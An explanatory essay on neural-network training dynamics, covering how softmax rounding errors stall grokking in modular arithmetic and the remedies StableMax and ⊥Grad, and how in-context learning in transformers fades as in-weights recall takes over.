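With fairly large training sets, networks began to generalize without weight decay, then stopped when collapse set in. They got furthest with 64-bit numbers, less far with 32-bit ones, and least far with 16-bit ones, which is strong evidence that rounding ended the learning in those runs. When networks trained on only 40% of the pairs, however, test accuracy didn't improve even with 64-bit numbers.

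With Adam and its variants, rounding gradients to zero may matter more than their gradual shrinking, because these optimisers can scale up a small gradient but not one that is exactly zero.

Prieto and colleagues' first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential with

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \ge 0 \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x < 0 . \end{cases}$$

StableMax changes much more slowly with the logits than softmax does. If two answers have logits of 10 and −10, softmax gives the second a probability of about two in a billion, while StableMax gives it 0.8%. With StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without regularization. Their weights grew substantially as they grokked, which shows that generalization doesn't require the weights to shrink.

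StableMax prevents rounding errors, but it also makes the loss fall much more slowly as the logits grow, so large residuals last longer. We therefore can't infer from its success whether fading gradients or rounding was the main obstacle. The comparison between number formats is better evidence about rounding because the loss function stays the same.

The second remedy changes the update. If $\theta$ is the list of weights and $g$ the gradient, the method, called ⊥Grad, uses only

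$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta .$$

A transformer was trained on subtraction modulo 113 using updates without the part that enlarges or shrinks all the weights together. It got every test pair right within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorizing without generalizing. A network can therefore learn the general solution without the long delay seen in grokking.

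Modular arithmetic itself does not cause the delay between memorizing the training data and generalizing. In the usual set-up, each number has its own input unit, which makes pairs easy to memorize. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-bit code, training and test accuracy rose together without regularization. The delay in the usual set-up resembles ordinary gradient starvation, with memorization as the easy solution.

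Rounding errors don't always end learning, though. In some networks without weight decay, sudden spikes in the loss accompany grokking. Nanda and colleagues produced such spikes by computing the loss with less precision, and Prieto and colleagues suggest that the spikes may rescue a network from complete collapse. Squared-error loss avoids the problem because a logit can overshoot its target. Shallow networks have grokked with that loss and no regularization, but networks with more than one hidden layer didn't in the same settings.

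Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay mainly selects the circuit that needs the smallest weights, while Prieto and colleagues argue that it mainly prevents runaway logits and rounding errors. The equations for two copies suggest that these explanations are more closely related than they seem. In those equations, weight decay preserved the residual, which let the errors favour one circuit over the other, although it didn't directly change the ratio between the circuits.

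The explanations still predict different outcomes for memorized answers without weight decay. StableMax and ⊥Grad might remove those answers, prevent the network from learning them, or let it learn waves strong enough to outweigh them. Test accuracy would be high in all three cases, but applying Nanda and colleagues' measurements to networks trained with each remedy would help to tell them apart.

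Researchers are still working on the numerical problem. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) cites Prieto and colleagues' paper along with earlier work on computing softmax accurately. Language models should have this problem less often on ordinary text than on tasks they can fit perfectly. Those are also the tasks where researchers would most like to know whether a simpler algorithm can still replace what the model has learned.

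## In-context learning that further training replaces

In the networks that learned modular addition, further training replaced memorized answers with a general method. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports the reverse in transformers that first learned a general method, in-context learning, then gradually lost it while the training loss was still falling.

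The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training prompt shows eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth drawing for the network to label. Three of the eight are of the same character as the ninth, and three are of one other character, so the network can't just pick the most common label. A character keeps the same label in every prompt.

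The network can therefore find a matching drawing in the prompt and copy its label, or recall the label from its weights. Researchers call the first in-context learning and the second in-weights learning, but I will mostly call them copying and recall. Copying is more general because it also works for characters that were not in the training data.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the model copied labels from the prompt by labelling two characters 0 and 1 at random, which made memorized labels useless. They tested recall of memorized labels with prompts that contained no other drawing of the character to be identified. In a 12-layer transformer trained on 1,600 characters, copying rose to a peak and then faded over a run of up to 50 million steps, while recall slowly improved. Earlier work on the same task had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so copying had looked permanent.

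At 32 prompts a step, the network saw at most 1.6 billion of about $10^{27}$ possible prompts, so it was not memorizing whole prompts. But there were only 32,000 drawings, and the network had to label each one about 50,000 times, which gave it plenty of opportunity to memorize the label.

How quickly copying faded depended on the data and the network:

| Change | Effect on copying |
|---|---|
| More characters | Higher peak, slower fading |
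| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher peak, faster fading |
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider embeddings | Higher peak, slower fading |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Later peak, slower fading |
| A few characters far more common than the rest | Copying never appears |

Most of the data effects make sense if copying lasts until recall works equally well. With more characters, each one appears less often, so the network takes longer to memorize its label.

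Copying also faded without any penalty on the weights. With a moderate squared-weight penalty, copying lasted for as long as the experiments ran, and recall faded instead. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than recall, so the penalty favoured the general method, as it did in modular addition. With penalties above 0.0001, copying also faded, but those networks never learned much recall either.

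### What replaces copying

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer like those some of them had used to study induction heads. Each prompt contained two labelled drawings of characters and a third for the model to label. The dataset had 12,800 characters, most of them made by flipping and rotating the originals.

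The strategy that replaced copying used the network's memory only to choose between the labels in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the finished network almost never produced it. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong drawing, the network preferred it to the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time.

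Swapping the two labels in the prompt showed which strategy dominated. If characters X and Y had labels 24 and 25 in training, the test prompt labelled X as 25 and Y as 24. When asked about X, a network that copies from the prompt would answer 25, while one that relies on memory would answer 24. Between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts, both strategies were present, and the answers shifted from copying to memory.

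The two strategies share most of their components. Copying relies on previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, as in the earlier network with eight induction heads. In constrained recall, the first-layer heads mostly attend to the label itself, apparently turning it into a representation of the character it stands for. The same second-layer heads then find the label that matches the query and copy it to the output.

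Singh and colleagues checked this by combining layers from different points in training, and found that the switch happened almost entirely in the first layer. When they paired the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from an earlier point, the network behaved much as it had at that earlier point, as long as the second layer had formed by then. When they kept the first layer from one point and took the second layer from later ones, the behaviour stayed the same.

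### How the two strategies help each other

Copying developed quickly when recall was also possible. When Singh and colleagues made recall useless by giving each prompt new random labels, the network stayed on a surprisingly long plateau before learning to copy. It quickly learned to copy when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished switching to constrained recall.

The network had already used that second layer for copying, so the layer might have kept something from that stage. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on prompts that only constrained recall could solve. Its second layer also helped a new network learn copying, but only if they took the layer after about 10 million to 32 million training prompts. Earlier versions were too undeveloped, and later ones had probably become too specialized.

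The order of learning matters too. When Singh and colleagues took a network that had fully learned constrained recall and trained it on the original prompts, copying did not appear. But constrained recall doesn't need copying to come first, since preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token blocked copying but barely changed how constrained recall developed.

On this account, constrained recall helps build the second layer, but copying uses that layer first because the first-layer part copying needs is quicker to learn. Constrained recall later takes over the first layer.

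### A model of the switch

Singh and colleagues describe this with four vectors. Vector $a$ stands for the first-layer part of copying, $d$ for the first-layer part of constrained recall, and $b$ and $c$ for the second-layer parts they share. Stars mark the target values. Gradient descent minimizes

$$L = \Bigl(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\Bigr)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

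The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. Progress on $b$ or $c$ helps both strategies, which is the cooperative part of the model.

The loss multiplies the errors of the two strategies, so improving either one lowers it. The constant $\mu$ makes copying slightly worse than constrained recall, because some loss remains even when copying is as good as it can be. The last term represents competition for the first layer and penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. Because $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has 20, $d$ learns about eight times more slowly with the scaling used in the simulations.

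A simplified version shows why copying first appears and then fades. Suppose training has already brought $b$ and $c$ to their targets, and let $x$ and $y$ be the strengths of copying and constrained recall, with 1 meaning fully learned. After rescaling, the loss is

$$L = \bigl((1-x)^2+\mu\bigr)(1-y)^2 + \alpha\,x^2y^2 .$$

Copying learns faster, so $x$ gets close to 1 while $y$ is still small. The remaining loss is then about $\mu(1-y)^2$, which keeps pushing $y$ up. As $y$ grows, copying has less error left to remove, but competition makes it more costly. The strength of copying that minimizes the loss is

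$$x = \frac{(1-y)^2}{(1-y)^2+\alpha y^2} .$$

The table uses the values from the simulation, $\mu = \alpha = 0.1$.

| Constrained recall, $y$ | Best strength of copying, $x$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.048 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.036 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss falls from each row of the table to the next, so gradient descent can replace a working strategy without the loss rising along the way. In-context learning fades mostly late in training, after constrained recall is already fairly strong.

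Constrained recall replaces copying only if both constants are nonzero. If $\mu$ is zero, copying leaves no loss, so training does not replace it. If $\alpha$ is zero, constrained recall still develops, but copying stays too, much as both modules did in the network trained on mixed digits and patterns. In this simplified version, the advantage $\mu$ also has to be large enough for a full switch. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.05$, training stops with copying at 0.97 and constrained recall at 0.35. The threshold is about $\mu = 0.076$, though it may differ in the full model, where $b$ and $c$ can keep changing.

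In the full model, constrained recall also got slightly worse for a short time while copying was forming. Singh and colleagues had not built this in, and when they looked again at the transformer's loss, they found the same dip in performance. The competition term is an assumption, though, because they chose it to represent what they saw in the first layer and did not derive it from the transformer's equations.

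### Leftover loss, weight cost or shared parts

The clearest evidence for leftover loss comes from a test based on the model. Copying normally requires attention to match two different drawings of the same character, which it does imperfectly. Singh and colleagues made this matching easier by putting the exact query drawing in the prompt. Copying then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. The network could still have memorized the labels, but this no longer offered much advantage. The change probably also made copying easier to learn, so it may have done more than set $\mu$ to zero.

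Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, give a different explanation, in which the strategies share no parts. Their network has one attention layer, which can copy, followed by an MLP, which can memorize. Their simplified model adds the logits from the two.

Each strategy can starve the other of gradient. Early on, copying grows at a rate proportional to the average residual that memorization leaves. If the MLP memorizes all the labels first, copying never develops, which happened with fewer than about 10,000 items to memorize. Near that number, some random starts led to copying and others to memorization, with few cases in between. Nguyen and Reddy measured how fast the MLP memorized and found that it had enough capacity for all the items, so speed explained the outcome better than a lack of capacity.

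If copying develops first, it slows memorization but doesn't stop it. Let $w$ be the strength of copying, $C$ a measure of how much the MLP has yet to memorize, and $\lambda$ the weight penalty on $w$. The loss is then roughly

$$C\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,w^2, \qquad\text{which is smallest when}\qquad w\,e^{w} = \frac{C}{\lambda} .$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the best value of $w$ is 5.2 when $C = 1$, 1.7 when $C = 0.01$ and 0.09 when $C = 0.0001$. As the MLP memorizes more labels, copying no longer reduces the loss enough to offset its weight penalty, so it fades. Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing and copying stays. Nguyen and Reddy also saw copying fade in their transformer when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights.

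Weight penalties can't fully explain the 2023 results, where copying faded even without one. When Singh and colleagues penalized only the attention layers, copying still faded, which fits both accounts. When they penalized only the MLPs or only the part that processes the images, copying faded less, presumably because the penalty made memorizing harder.

The two accounts agree that copying should survive if the strategies share no parts and the weights aren't penalized. Removing it therefore takes something besides leftover loss, either a weight penalty or competition for shared parts.

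The evidence for competition is less direct. Wider embeddings slowed the fading in the 2023 networks, and in separate tests they consistently helped networks that could only memorize but not networks that could only copy. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that width reduced competition. But width changes many things at once, and the layer-swapping experiments show which layer changed, not whether it lacked room for both strategies. A more direct test would add new first-layer heads just before copying starts to fade and freeze the existing ones. If copying still faded, competition for the existing heads could not be the reason.

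Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked for a rule that predicts the switch without examining the weights. In one of their three tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns and predicts the colour of the next ball. It can estimate the colour proportions from the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn, or it can memorize the training urns and infer which one the balls came from. Memorizing gives better predictions on the training urns but is more complex.

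With a moderate number of urns, the networks estimated first and memorized later. Wurgaft and colleagues predict that the time before the switch grows as

$$\left(\frac{\text{extra complexity of memorizing}}{\text{loss that memorizing saves}}\right)^{1/(1-s)} ,$$

where $s$ describes how quickly the loss falls during training. If $s$ were 0.5, halving the saving would quadruple the time. More urns make memorizing more complex and save less, so the time should grow faster than the number of urns, and in their experiments it did. The rule has only three fitted constants and predicts the networks' outputs closely, but it describes behaviour and doesn't identify what inside the network removes the old strategy.

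It does help explain why the more general strategy can come first. Estimating needs no knowledge of particular urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) shows by calculation, for a related task, that a simplified transformer can come close to such a strategy before any training, because its initially uniform attention already averages over the prompt.

Wurgaft and colleagues' networks memorized more when their MLPs were wider, while in the 2023 experiments copying lasted longer when the embeddings were wider. These results needn't conflict, because a wider MLP mostly adds room for memorizing, while all parts of the network use the embeddings.

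### Replications and language models

Other groups have seen the same fading. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) used Omniglot with fixed labels and found that copying rose early, then declined as recall improved. Networks that gained layers during training, or reused the same layers several times, relied more on copying than an ordinary network of the same effective depth.

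Whether in-context learning fades depends on the training data. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, trained small transformers on artificial data and found that copying from context faded first for common classes, which are easier to memorize. When they added enough noise to the inputs, memory became unreliable and copying never faded. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), in-context learning declined quickly when training paired each question with random examples, but held steady or improved when at least some of the examples resembled the question.

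There is less evidence from language models. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of language models trained on books and Wikipedia. They tested whether a classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell nouns from adjectives in sentences like "The dog is happy". They then replaced the noun and adjective with random vectors, so that only a word's position indicated its type. The classifier's accuracy on the random words rose early in the model's training and fell to chance by the end. They saw a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B.

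This may overstate how much the model lost. Anand and colleagues trained the classifier on real words, and as the model learned more about those words, random vectors may have become less like anything the classifier had seen. But performance on random words also faded in a small artificial version of the task, where they scored the network's own answers. Regularization didn't prevent the decline, but repeatedly resetting the word embeddings during training did, because the network could no longer rely on information stored in them. Resetting them only early in training let a network use memory for common words and context for rare ones.

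Chan and colleagues further trained Gemini Nano 1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, on eight questions about where people live. Before this training, if the prompt said that Kaitlyn lived in an invented city, the model always gave that city as the answer. Afterwards it sometimes gave the city it had memorized instead. This shows that new memories can override the prompt, but not that the model lost its general ability to use context.

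Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the fading of in-context learning had gone unnoticed in large language models because the many rare words in text delay it. Text also keeps introducing new names and facts that no model could have memorized. Copying from context still lowers the loss on those passages, which favors preserving it during training. The Omniglot task lacked this pressure because its labels never changed.
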